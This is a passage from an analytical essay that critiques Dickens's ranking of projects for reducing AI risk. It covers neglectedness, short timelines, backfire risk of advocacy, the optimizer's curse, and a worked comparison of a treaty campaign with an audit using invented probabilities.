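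| Look for ways to protect animals once AI has transformed society | A few months of research may find useful projects in a neglected area | The research may find nothing good |

Dickens did much of his ranking before he compared any projects. He set aside technical research because it already receives much more money and he was not well placed to find the gaps in it. He set aside policy research for similar reasons, citing Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates. He then examined only two areas, advocacy about extinction and the treatment of animals. The four projects are therefore his favourites within those areas, and he never compared them with the best technical project.

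His case for work on animals shows how neglect can affect a ranking. He supposes there is a 20 percent chance that AI which serves human wishes will still be bad for animals. Work on this problem gets much less than 20 percent of the money that AI safety gets, so he suggests that an extra pound might achieve more there. This assumes that a pound buys about as much progress on either problem once each has had its fair share of money. A field may also be short of money because funders have looked at it and found little they could usefully do.

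Dickens also prefers work that could produce results quickly, because he thinks there is a 25 to 75 percent chance that AI will transform society within five years. The chance that time is short is also a reason to demand less evidence before acting. He isn't very worried about passing imperfect laws, because governments can change them later. In a brief look at past cases, he found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not, though he also found counterexamples. If weak laws usually became permanent, the risk of locking in bad measures would be a stronger reason to wait.

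Dickens takes the risk of backfire seriously but has little evidence about how large it is. His earlier research found that peaceful protests increase public support, and he infers that milder kinds of advocacy are unlikely to do harm, though he admits he has no direct evidence for this. He also believes that past warnings about AI encouraged some people to build it. He therefore recommends that advocates stress the danger of AI instead of its importance, but he keeps advocacy on his list.

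He spent three months on the review, with only an hour on some topics, and has no background in policy. With estimates this rough, leaving the top four unranked makes sense, because the differences between them are probably smaller than the errors. The optimizer's curse still applies to the choice of those four from a longer list.

A campaign for an international treaty on AI did not make the top four. Dickens counts its "short causal chain" in its favour, since a treaty that stopped the most dangerous work would directly protect everyone, but he says there is little political will for one. To use invented numbers again, if the campaign had a 0.01 chance of producing a treaty and the treaty had a 0.9 chance of working, the campaign would have a 0.009 chance of success. That is a quarter of the audit's chance, even though the campaign has three fewer steps. If both cost the same and neither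 backfired, the campaign would still be the better choice if the treaty prevented a loss more than four times as large as the one the audit would prevent.
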